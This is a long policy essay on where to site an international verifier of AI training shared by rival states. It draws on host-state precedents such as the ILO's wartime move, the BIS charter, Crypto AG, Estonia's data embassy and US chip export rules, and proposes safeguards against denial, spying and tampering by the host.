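Neutrality can give a host a reason to expel an organisation. The International Labour Office, the secretariat of the International Labour Organization (ILO), had worked in Geneva since 1920 under Switzerland's protection. In April 1939 the Nelson Evening Mail's *International Labour Office* (1939) reported Swiss advice that the office would have to leave within 24 hours if war broke out, because its presence might compromise Swiss neutrality.

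Mayer, in *The ILO during World War II*, describes a Swiss government that wavered between insisting that all the ILO's staff stay and threatening to expel them all if Switzerland was invaded. It wanted to keep a prestigious organization without giving Germany a grievance.

In December 1939 the League of Nations met in Geneva to discuss the Soviet invasion of Finland. A senior German official warned the Swiss that if they let the meeting become a platform for Allied propaganda, Germany would be entitled to demand that they put their neutrality in order. The Swiss had already obtained a promise from the League's Secretary-General that nobody would mention the wider war. A neutral host had therefore limited what an international body could discuss in its own building, without breaching any immunity.

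After France fell in June 1940, Germany and Italy controlled almost all the territory around Switzerland. In *John Gilbert Winant*, a memoir of the ILO's American director, his staff member Riegelman Lubin recalls that the Swiss told the ILO they feared for their neutrality if it kept holding international meetings in Geneva, and suggested that it find somewhere else to work. Winant cabled Washington through the American consul general, Tittmann, that "practical continuance here is impossible" and asked to move about sixty people to North America.

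The United States, still neutral, refused to host the ILO. Secretary of State Hull replied that the office needed an independent status, which he could not assure without Congress and could not ask Congress for then. Riegelman Lubin adds that Hull feared the move would harm talks about sending ships to Britain and that opponents of the war would exploit it. An earlier refuge had also failed, because the ILO had leased a hotel for fifty officials in the French spa town of Vichy, where Marshal Pétain's government settled in the summer of 1940.

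Canada, which was at war with Germany, took in the office. Winant accepted space at McGill University in Montreal on 16 August 1940, and about forty officials of eighteen nationalities moved there. France's Vichy government objected to its citizens working in a country at war, so the French officials had to stay in the United States at first. Canada settled the office's privileges and immunities only in August 1941. The ILO returned to Geneva in 1948, according to ICAO, the civil aviation agency in Montreal.

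The move saved the ILO because it no longer had to serve both sides. Germany, Italy and Japan had left, and Winant's cable called the organisation "an agency of democracy". A verifier could not move to one rival's ally and keep the other's trust. Its members would do better to judge a neutral site by who could surround or threaten the host in a war. Switzerland's legal neutrality did not change between 1930 and 1940, but its surroundings became much more dangerous.

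### The bank that enemies went on using

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, stayed in Switzerland through the same war. Governments founded it in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War, so it needed the trust of states that had recently fought each other. It was a limited company in form, like the European XFEL, but it had far stronger legal protection.

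Article 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) makes the bank's property and the deposits entrusted to it immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from seizure, confiscation and similar measures, including bans on moving gold or currency across the border. The bank's statutes prevail over any present or future Swiss law that conflicts with them. Disputes with the Swiss government go to an international tribunal.

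Switzerland could not change these terms alone either. In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), it promised Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan that it would not repeal or amend the bank's charter without their agreement. If Switzerland had broken the charter, it would have wronged all six states, including powerful neighbours on both sides of the Second World War. CERN has no such guarantee, since Switzerland can end their agreement by giving notice.

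The promise held. In May 1940, when the Swiss feared an invasion, the bank moved from Basel, on the German border, to a mountain village. It returned in the autumn. Its board stopped meeting, but directors from countries at war with each other kept their seats under an American president, and Germany went on paying interest on the bank's investments there. The treaty terms may not be the only reason the promise held, since both sides had money in the bank and Germany found it a useful financial channel to the outside world.

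The host state's protection did not keep the BIS from handling gold that Germany had taken from occupied countries. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak central bank ordered the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold that it held in London to an account of Germany's central bank. The Czech directors had signed under duress, but the order looked valid and the BIS carried it out. During the war, Germany made some of its payments to the BIS in looted gold, and the BIS returned 3.7 tonnes of it in 1948. At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, the Allies were angry enough to call for the bank's liquidation, though they later dropped the demand.

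The Czech transfer is the closest of these cases to tampering, though nobody broke into the bank or seized anything, and the Swiss had no part in it. A verifier could make the same mistake by acting on a properly signed message from a frightened official.

The bank has since taken sides. In March 2022 it suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services and meetings, which it did not do to any warring state's central bank between 1939 and 1945.

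### A Swiss label on weak ciphers

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to governments, many of which chose it because they trusted neither American nor Soviet equipment. In 1970 American intelligence and the West German foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company. It sold some customers machines with weakened encryption, which its owners could break. Iran was a customer, and the Americans read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that led to the Claims Tribunal.

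Journalists revealed the foreign ownership of Crypto AG in February 2020. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, then questioned 32 current and former officials and examined the services' files. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service did not stop this, and began collecting technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too. It later secured this knowledge with American consent.

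The GPDel found that only the head of the Swiss service and one or two others knew of the operation. When the federal police investigated the company in 1994, after Iran had jailed one of its salesmen, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the firm. The defence minister did not know. In 2017 the director of the successor service declined a written note on the matter, and no defence minister heard of the operation until August 2019. Four months later officials found eight boxes of files about the company in a store outside the Federal Archives.

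The GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, but that the cooperation was lawful and still would be. Swiss law lets the intelligence service and a foreign partner jointly use a company in Switzerland to gather information about other countries. If the Swiss service takes part, the foreign service's work does not count as the crime of spying on a foreign state from Swiss soil. The committee objected mainly that ministers had not been able to weigh the political risk.

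The GPDel found no case in which Crypto AG had supplied the Swiss authorities with weak encryption. It explained that the authorities could check the machines' designs and even influence them, while other buyers relied on Switzerland's reputation.

This weakens the argument from reputation, and the aftermath weakens it further. In its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Bundesrat, Switzerland's government, wrote that the affair had not harmed the credibility of its foreign policy and that other states had hardly reacted. It was judging its own conduct, and some governments may have complained in private or quietly bought elsewhere. Still, if half a century of eavesdropping through a Swiss company did Switzerland so little harm, fear of exposure can't be relied on to make a host state behave well.

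Whether the affair breached neutrality is disputed. The government denied that it broke the Hague Convention of 1907, since the article at issue concerns restrictions a state places on countries at war. The international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it was a clear violation, because Switzerland had acted as America's "sidekick" in spying on potential enemies. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question mattered only if the authorities knew. The GPDel's findings do not settle whether they did, because the intelligence service knew and the ministers did not.

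A verifier would be harder to capture in the way Crypto AG was, because Crypto AG was a private manufacturer with no immunity and no foreign governments on its board. But the verifier would still have to buy its locks, cables and computers from outside suppliers. Its members should expect to examine the equipment themselves, as the Swiss did. They could also ask the host to promise by treaty that its intelligence services will neither operate against the verifier nor help anyone else do so. The promise would be hard to enforce, but it would at least make such an operation unlawful.

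### The car park next to the chemical weapons inspectors

A host must also protect its guests from outsiders. The Netherlands has a "special duty", under its letters with the Claims Tribunal, to guard the premises against intrusion and disturbance. Such protection requires police and a capable counter-intelligence service, whatever the host's foreign policy.

The Dutch had to use theirs in April 2018 for another organisation they host, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states have given up such weapons. It was then working on the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and on a suspected chemical attack in Syria. Four Russian military intelligence officers flew in on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The car's boot contained equipment for breaking into the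 building's wireless network.

Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught them on 13 April before they got in. The Netherlands put them on a plane to Moscow the same day and kept their equipment. It did not prosecute them, and it waited until October to publish the evidence, with their names and photographs. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip.

Swiss neutrality evidently did not deter the officers, who also had train tickets to Switzerland. Dutch investigators believed their next target was the laboratory at Spiez, which analyses samples for the OPCW. One of the officers' laptops had been used in Lausanne in 2016, during a conference on doping in sport.

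The Netherlands was not a neutral host in this case. It had joined its allies in blaming Russia for the Salisbury poisoning, and it expelled agents of Russia, an OPCW member. A strictly neutral host would have owed the organisation the same protection, but it might have had less help from Britain and more reason to keep the matter quiet. An intelligence service that can spot an antenna in a hotel car park could also place one there, so the members of a verification body need some defence against spying by the host.

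### Who decides whether a host is neutral?

Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion of Ukraine. It considered this compatible with neutrality because the law of neutrality concerns military help. It also refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states, and in August 2022 it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

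The quarrel interrupted work that had nothing to do with Ukraine. A committee drafting a new Syrian constitution was due to hold its ninth round of talks in Geneva in July 2022. The round did not take place because Russia, the Syrian government's main backer, objected to the city, and the committee had not met again when that government fell in December 2024. Russia and the United States also used to meet in Geneva to discuss compliance with New START, their last nuclear arms treaty. They chose Cairo for a meeting in November 2022, but Russia called it off at the last moment. The venue may have been an excuse in both cases, since the Syrian talks had been making no progress and Russia canceled the nuclear meeting even though it had been moved to another city.

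A host is neutral only as long as each rival accepts it as neutral. A rival can withdraw that acceptance after the host changes its policy, or simply when an inspection becomes inconvenient, and may use this as an excuse to stop cooperating with the verifier. Members could reduce this risk by stating in the treaty that a dispute with the host does not suspend anyone's duties to the verifier.

Rivals have been flexible about where they talk:

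| Date | Who met | Where |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | United States and Russia | Riyadh |
| April and May 2025 | United States and Iran | Muscat and Rome |
| May 2025 | United States and China | Geneva |
| May to July 2025 | Russia and Ukraine | Istanbul |
| August 2025 | United States and Russia | Alaska |
| January and February 2026 | United States, Russia and Ukraine | Abu Dhabi, then Geneva |
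| February 2026 | United States and Iran | Muscat, then Geneva |

Talks have been held in Italy and Turkey, which are in NATO, and in Alaska, which belongs to one of the parties. Russia came back to Geneva while the Swiss sanctions were still in force. The governments seem to have asked whether a host could talk to both sides and keep order for two days, and legal neutrality was neither necessary nor sufficient. A good host also could not make the talks succeed. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran two days after the last Geneva round. States may well accept a city for a meeting but reject it for a building that holds their secrets, because a delegation can take its papers home in the evening.

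### Denial, spying and tampering

Neutrality should help most against denial, since a host with no stake in a dispute has little to gain from stopping a facility's work. The record supports this only in part. Switzerland respected the charter of the Bank for International Settlements through a world war, but it asked the International Labour Office to leave in order to stay neutral. The Netherlands has not obstructed the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, although it is allied to the United States. The evidence suggests that an institution is better protected when the host cannot change the terms alone and when rivals would both lose money or claims if it closed. A site far from either side's army would also help.

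The joint institutions are weak tests of whether a host will refrain from spying. The parties to a case before the Claims Tribunal show each other most of their evidence, so the Dutch had few secrets to steal. Crypto AG is a better test, and it suggests that a neutral host can gain from spying. Small intelligence services depend on trading with large ones. The GPDel found that breaking the weak ciphers had improved Switzerland's standing among foreign services, and access to a verifier full of rivals' secrets would be worth much more in such a trade.

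A neutral host's good intentions do not guarantee that a facility is safe from tampering, because the few people able to interfere may do so without telling their government. Both sides find the Claims Tribunal's awards credible because judges from each side hear the evidence and can publish a dissent. That safeguard would work equally well in a country that nobody considered neutral.

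## Can a data centre be given the protection of an international laboratory?

A shared verifier that re-runs declared AI training would need the same protection from searches, lawsuits and closure as CERN or ITER, but a data centre is easier to steal from and to shut down. A large AI model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, and an intruder can copy it without changing the original, so the theft would be harder to notice than the removal of a magnet from CERN.

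A data centre stops within seconds of losing power unless it has batteries and generators, and its members need outside network connections to send it work and receive the results. Its chips become outdated within a few years, and American companies design most of the best ones, so a state other than the host can also interrupt its work.

### Files on someone else's machines

The inviolability of archives began as a rule for paper documents. CERN's 1955 agreement with Switzerland protects the organisation's archives and every document the organisation owns or holds. CERN's 2004 *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* covers documents "in whatever form held" and protects them "wherever located and by whomsoever held".

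Suppose CERN rents storage from a company in Geneva, and the police bring a warrant for one of the company's discs. Under the Protocol, CERN's files on the disc are its documents in digital form, even though a contractor holds them. CERN could argue much the same under the 1955 agreement, but it would have to show that a file is a document and that CERN owns or holds it on another firm's disc. This is harder to show for data than for paper, because many legal systems do not treat data as something a person can own. CERN could use the Protocol's newer wording in Switzerland only if Switzerland had joined the Protocol, which it had not done by 2007.

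Even the newer wording does not protect the contractor's machine. If the contractor went bankrupt, its creditors could have the machine switched off and argue that they had not touched CERN's documents. The contractor's logs of who connected and how much computing they used are another gap, because the logs probably belong to the contractor. If a verifier used a contractor, such logs could reveal whose AI model it was examining. The verifier should therefore own its machines, and its treaty should cover everything that anyone stores, runs or records on them.

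The words "wherever located" bind only the states that have joined the Protocol. If a storage company keeps a backup or has its parent company in a state that has not joined, a court there could order it to hand over the files without breaching any obligation to CERN.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps most of its government records in digital form and wanted copies beyond the reach of an invader. In June 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to set up a data embassy, a data centre in one state that holds another state's data under protection much like an embassy's. GovInsider reported that Estonia planned to store ten priority databases there, including its treasury system and its registers of pensions and identity documents. Patrick Houtsch, the head of Luxembourg's government computing centre, told Euronews (2019) that a commercial cloud service could not have given Estonia the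 same guarantees about protecting the data and knowing where they were.

Luxembourg's *Projet de loi portant approbation* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) contains the agreement's ten articles and an explanatory note. According to the note, the centre is not legally an embassy. The negotiators borrowed most of the centre's immunities from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but the Convention itself does not apply.

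**Premises.** Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in working order and must admit Estonia's authorised representative. Estonia owns the machines inside, and they are immune from "every form of legal process", so a landlord's creditors could not seize them. Luxembourg must protect the space to the same standard as its own, which the note takes to mean NATO's physical security standards. Estonia still depends on Luxembourg for access to the building that houses the space.

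Under Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, no Luxembourg official may enter the data centre without Estonia's prior approval. In a fire or another dangerous emergency that calls for immediate protective measures, the authorities may presume approval. The agreement does not limit what rescuers may do inside or require them to report afterwards. It has no security reservation like those in CERN's agreements, so Luxembourg could not invoke national security to justify a search.

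All the data and systems that Estonia stores in the room count as its archives, so there is no need to decide whether a file is a document. This protection applies only in the room, while CERN's Protocol protects a document wherever it goes, and a verifier would need both. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg protects communications more strongly than CERN's agreement with Switzerland or ITER's with France. It forbids censorship and any harm to the confidentiality of messages, so Luxembourg would break the treaty if it tapped the cable. Estonia may also encrypt its messages.

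No article of the agreement mentions electricity. The duty to provide premises "in full working condition" presumably includes it, and the lease may add details. If a disaster interrupts communications, the centre gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission, but the agreement makes no such promise for power. Europe, by contrast, promised ITER a supply specified in megawatts. Estonia can accept this gap because the room in Luxembourg holds copies and the originals are in Estonia. A verifier would have no second set of machines to fall back on unless its members paid for one.

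**Termination.** Either state may end the agreement on 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and machines only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it does its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can collect them. This rule would suit a country under occupation, but the members of a verifier would have to agree in advance who receives the files if there is a dispute between them.

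Disputes go to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. If either side fails to appoint one within three months, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so. But the agreement gives no immunity to people, so it would not protect an Estonian technician who knew the passwords from arrest or a court summons. Estonia could accept that because the host is a fellow member of NATO and the European Union, but rivals would need the staff immunities that CERN and ITER have.

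### A treaty or a statute

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners of war and traces missing people, also chose Luxembourg for its work on data protection. In January 2022 it discovered that hackers had broken into servers in Switzerland holding data on more than 515,000 people and remained in the system for about 70 days. Later that year the ICRC opened a "delegation for cyberspace" in Luxembourg to develop and test safer systems. The ICRC is neither a state nor a treaty organisation, so its immunities depend on what each host grants it. The delegation has employees, unlike Estonia's room of servers, so its protection has to cover people as well as data.

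Other countries have sought to give foreign data a special status through legislation. Bahrain issued a decree in 2018 that applies the law of a foreign customer's own country to data the customer stores in Bahrain. On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would go further. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub and a form of data embassy in which a private data centre hosts a foreign entity's data under foreign law. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), a foreign government would run the first type, the private hub, by itself. The draft is also meant to attract companies.

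The consultation closed in May 2025. In December 2025, Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* noted that no final text had appeared, and in June 2026 Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* still described the draft as under review. There is no public sign that it has since become law.

A private hub would also need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest state, which could make it as secure as Estonia's centre. A company relying on the statute alone would be less secure, because the host could amend or repeal the statute without anyone else's consent. The company might then have a claim for its losses, but it could not insist on keeping its immunity.

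| Source of protection | Who can end it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Statute of the host | The host alone | Whatever the host's law provides at the time |
| Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg | Either state | 24 months |
| CERN's agreement with Switzerland | Either side, if talks on revision fail | Two years |
| Charter of the Bank for International Settlements | Switzerland, with the consent of six other states | None fixed |

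Rivals would do best to copy the bank's charter, although two years' notice would at least allow time to move a data centre's machines.

The Saudi plan also depended on a state other than the host, the United States, which was restricting Saudi access to American chips. According to Computer Weekly, analysts had expected the hub law to help Saudi Arabia obtain them. In May 2025 the United States dropped the restrictions, so Saudi Arabia could get the chips without the law. That month Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a sale of 18,000 chips to a Saudi state fund.

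### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, sits in The Hague and has immunities under an agreement with the Netherlands. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The United States, which is not a member of the Court, announced sanctions on 6 February 2025 and applied them to the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. An American company that provides services to a person under such sanctions risks prosecution.

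In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. According to heise online's *Criminal Court*, the AP also found that other service providers had cut back their work for the Court because they feared the American authorities.

Microsoft disputed the report. According to Lawfare, its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not ceased or suspended its services to the Court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports the company's argument that the Court moved Khan's email to Proton. But a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both accounts could be true if the Court cut Khan off so that Microsoft could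 go on serving everyone else. Nobody has published enough to show who made the decision, but it is hard to see why Khan would have lost the account without the sanctions.

The Court relied on American technology for more than one email account. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) pointed out that Microsoft was a key technology partner of the prosecutor's office, which receives evidence through an online platform. Later in 2025, Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reported that Washington was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole Court, which could affect its use of American technology. TechSpot reported that the Court had confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative. In 2026, *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* still described the Court as significantly dependent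 on American IT companies for its daily work.

The Netherlands had complied with the host-state agreement throughout. No Dutch official entered the Court or seized a file, so the Court had no grounds for complaint under the agreement. The United States had made no promise to the Court, and Microsoft had to obey American law whatever immunities the Court had in The Hague.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

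Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing power from chips it was not allowed to buy. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese customers could therefore use American chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example.

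The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026 with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

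Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, or far fewer of the newest ones. An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, because their computing power is added together. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made machine does not avoid the limit either.

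The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them.

The host state may come under pressure too. The United States is considering import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A verifier in one of those five countries would need American permission for its chips even if China were not a member.

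### Could the rule reach a verifier shared with China?

Suppose the United States and China both belong to a verification body in Geneva, which buys 2,000 advanced American chips and uses them to re-run part of a Chinese company's declared training. The body is based in Switzerland, but the rule also covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" an entity based in China.

If the Chinese company could log in and run its own programs, the rule would very probably apply. The verifier would have a better case if only its own staff ran the work and the company received only a finding, because the company would then gain no usable computing power. An American official could still argue that the verifier was computing "for" its Chinese member. It is also unclear whether the Chinese government would count, because the rule's introduction uses "entities" in some places and "companies"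 in others. Given this uncertainty, a careful supplier would ask the US government before shipping 2,000 chips.

China could not avoid the problem by buying its share of the machines itself. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that an older rule requires a licence for advanced chips meant for entities headquartered in China, wherever the chips are sent.

The United States already exempts some international inspectors from export licences. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out standing exceptions for the IAEA's nuclear safeguards and the OPCW's chemical weapons inspections. The IAEA must keep control of the equipment and return it to one of its offices when it is no longer needed. Citizens of countries on an American terrorism list may not use certain upgraded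 computers without permission, even if they work for the IAEA. The United States could write a similar exception for a verifier, but it might also try to decide which of the verifier's staff could use the machines.

The same regulation has an exception for civil organisations such as the European Space Agency, but only if every member government is on an American list of cooperating states. The United Nations does not qualify, and neither would a verifier with China as a member. Another exception covers equipment for an American government programme with an international organisation. It requires written approval from the head of a US agency and a contract between that agency and the supplier. Under this exception, the verifier's machines would come through the American government, so China would want to take them apart before trusting them.

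*Part 740* allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to revoke any of these exceptions without notice for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and to order a shipment already on its way to turn back. An exception therefore has the same weakness as a host's statute. To fix that, the supplier states would have to promise in the verifier's founding treaty to keep licensing the chips, spare parts and software it needs. The treaty should also exempt the verifier's staff from sanctions over their official work.

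A supplier state could break that promise as well, so the verifier should hold several years of spare parts from the start and avoid software that stops working without the maker's approval. The verifier could also buy some of its chips from China. Neither side could then shut down all the machines by withholding supplies, but the engineers would have to check two kinds of hardware.

### Detecting a secret entry

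The hackers who broke into the Red Cross's servers went unnoticed for ten weeks, and Crypto AG's customers used weakened machines for decades. Inviolability would not have revealed either compromise, so a verifier's members would need physical and technical ways to detect one.

Seals are the simplest of these. Each member can put its own seals on the doors, machines and cable joints, and record a random feature of each, such as its pattern of scratches or glitter. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to reproduce every member's seals exactly. A broken seal shows that someone opened a door but not what they copied, so the files also need encryption, with the keys divided among rival members. A stolen disc would then be unreadable unless those members colluded.

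Guards from at least two rival states should be on duty together, because a host could bribe or threaten one guard more easily than a pair who report to different governments. Guards would be little use against a device already inside a machine when it arrives. To find such devices, each member needs the right to pick machines at random and have its own engineers take them apart, both at delivery and later. These checks cannot prove that the remaining machines are clean, but they make it risky to tamper with many machines.

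A host can learn some things about a data centre without entering it. If the host supplies the electricity, it can measure when the machines are busy and perhaps guess what kind of work they are doing. Batteries or a deliberately steady load would hide some of this.

All these measures need legal permission. Estonia's agreement provides access for one state's representative, but a verifier's host would have to admit foreign guards and testing equipment and let suspect parts leave the country for examination. The treaty should also state what happens when someone finds a broken seal. Members could, for example, set aside any finding made since the last sound inspection until engineers from both sides had checked the machines. Otherwise the host could dismiss the damage as an accident, and a member that disliked a finding could discredit it by breaking a seal.

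## Where could a verifier shared by rivals be sited?

Seals, guards and divided encryption keys help members detect secret entry to a shared verifier, but the choice of site determines who is best placed to attempt it. Researchers have written much about how to verify AI agreements since 2025, but very little about which country would host the shared machines.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their measures into 34 types. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and three include re-running declared computing work. None of the 34 types concerns the location of a shared facility, and the comparison excludes legal and sovereignty problems.

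### What researchers have proposed

One of those eight proposals, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), does discuss the site at some length and suggests using two data centres. The first is on the territory of the state that has to prove its compliance. While that state trains or runs an AI model there, special hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that make any later change to the data detectable without revealing the data.

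The second is a "neutral data center", run by a third state or an international institution, with hardware that both sides have checked. The state under inspection later sends its full records there, encrypted. Software reviewed by both sides checks that the records match the earlier codes, tests them against the agreed rules and releases only the result. The centre then deletes the records in a way that both sides can verify, so it holds a state's secrets only during a check. A spying host would therefore have much less to steal than it would from a permanent archive.

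Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the host could still seize the building by force, restrict which people and equipment reach it, and monitor the signals that leave it. But they think a neutral state may be one of the best options, and they expect the location to be a key part of any negotiation. They also think construction could start at once, although nobody has published a robust solution to the building's security problems.

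They also argue that hosting the centre would give a state little or no diplomatic or military power, and that spreading the work over several countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. The first claim is too optimistic. Chile obtained a tenth of the observing time on European telescopes, and the United States used visas to end a Palestinian diplomat's candidacy, so a host can gain something specific without becoming more powerful in general. The second claim is stronger, but it depends on how many sites must work at once.

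Other technical proposals mostly leave the choice of site open. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on the cable between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic for later checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows trusted chips to analyse the evidence either at the inspected data centre or elsewhere.

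*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would leave large data centres where they are and monitor them. The treaty does not require the centres to be far from cities, because many are already near one and the parties could probably shut them down without much collateral damage.

### Laboratories, summits and an organisation in Shanghai

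Politicians and researchers use "CERN for AI" to mean a public competitor to the large AI companies, an institute that tests their models, more computing power for European firms, or a single international project to build the most advanced systems. Only the testing institute is much like a verifier.

The European Union's version is mainly about industry. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to repeat CERN's success and announced 200 billion euros of investment. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* describes a planned network of centres with no single headquarters. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally aimed at EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

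Switzerland's readiness to host was also limited. Its communications minister, Albert Rösti, offered to hold the next AI summit, but on a CERN for AI his department told Swissinfo only that it was "generally open to such collaborations" and that there were no concrete discussions about hosting one. Hosting a verifier would be a larger commitment than hosting a summit of a few days, because for years the government would have to keep its own police out of a building that held other countries' secrets.

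Two proposals for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, treat the host country differently. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would let investors worldwide own shares in AGI companies, which any technologically capable country could host. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a single international project modelled on Intelsat, which began as a treaty organisation for communications satellites. One aim of the project is to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A country at risk of becoming one would also be a poor place for its rivals to send their secrets.

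China has gone beyond proposals. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Five more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first to approve the agreement, and the organization had 38 founding members by then (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

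The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, and its published aims do not include inspecting anyone's AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) does not list the United States among the founders. If the organisation later took on verification, it would do so on Chinese territory, while the United States had no vote on its staff or immunities. But China first proposed the organisation only a year before the signing, which shows that a determined host can start a new organisation quickly.

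The Netherlands made a separate host-state agreement with the United Nations for a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, part of the UN's crime research institute. The agreement is a smaller precedent and would not cover a verifier, but Dutch officials have at least negotiated immunities for an international body that works on AI.

### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some supporters of binding limits on AI think a joint laboratory is a distraction. They argue that the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research, and that a new public laboratory would lag behind the leading companies. They want states to agree on limits first and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA, whose staff visit facilities that others own and run. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

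An inspectorate is easier to site because its seat is mostly offices. The host cannot stop inspections abroad by cutting off the electricity, and the staff can leave if they have to, as the International Labour Office did in 1940. However, every inspected state becomes a host when inspectors arrive. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by giving the OPCW legal capacity and immunities in each member state and anywhere else under that state's control. According to the OPCW's draft agreement with its members, a separate annex on verification sets out the privileges and immunities of its staff during inspections. An AI inspectorate would need similar rights in every country with a large data centre.

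Inspectors could also leak secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that an operator can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. They suggest that human assessors might work inside a closed data centre and report only whether the state had complied, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from outside. Afterwards, the assessors might have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for some years.

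An inspectorate would therefore still need shared machines for material that no inspector should read. The IAEA divides its work in a similar way. Its inspectors collect samples, and laboratories analyse them, including its own at Seibersdorf near Vienna. An inspectorate could keep its offices in one city and its machines in several others.

### The options compared

Each type of site gives someone the means to stop the verifier, read its secrets or alter its findings.

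| Site | Denial | Spying | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival's territory | The host can stop every check | The host is close to the other side's secrets | The host can try to alter findings about itself |
| A neutral state | Less motive, same means | The host can trade what it learns | Less motive, but officials may secretly help one side |
| An existing seat, such as Vienna or Geneva | The host has more organisations to lose | Many foreign services already work there | Much as in any neutral state |
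| Across a border | Either host can stop a single machine | Two hosts have access | Each host can watch the other |
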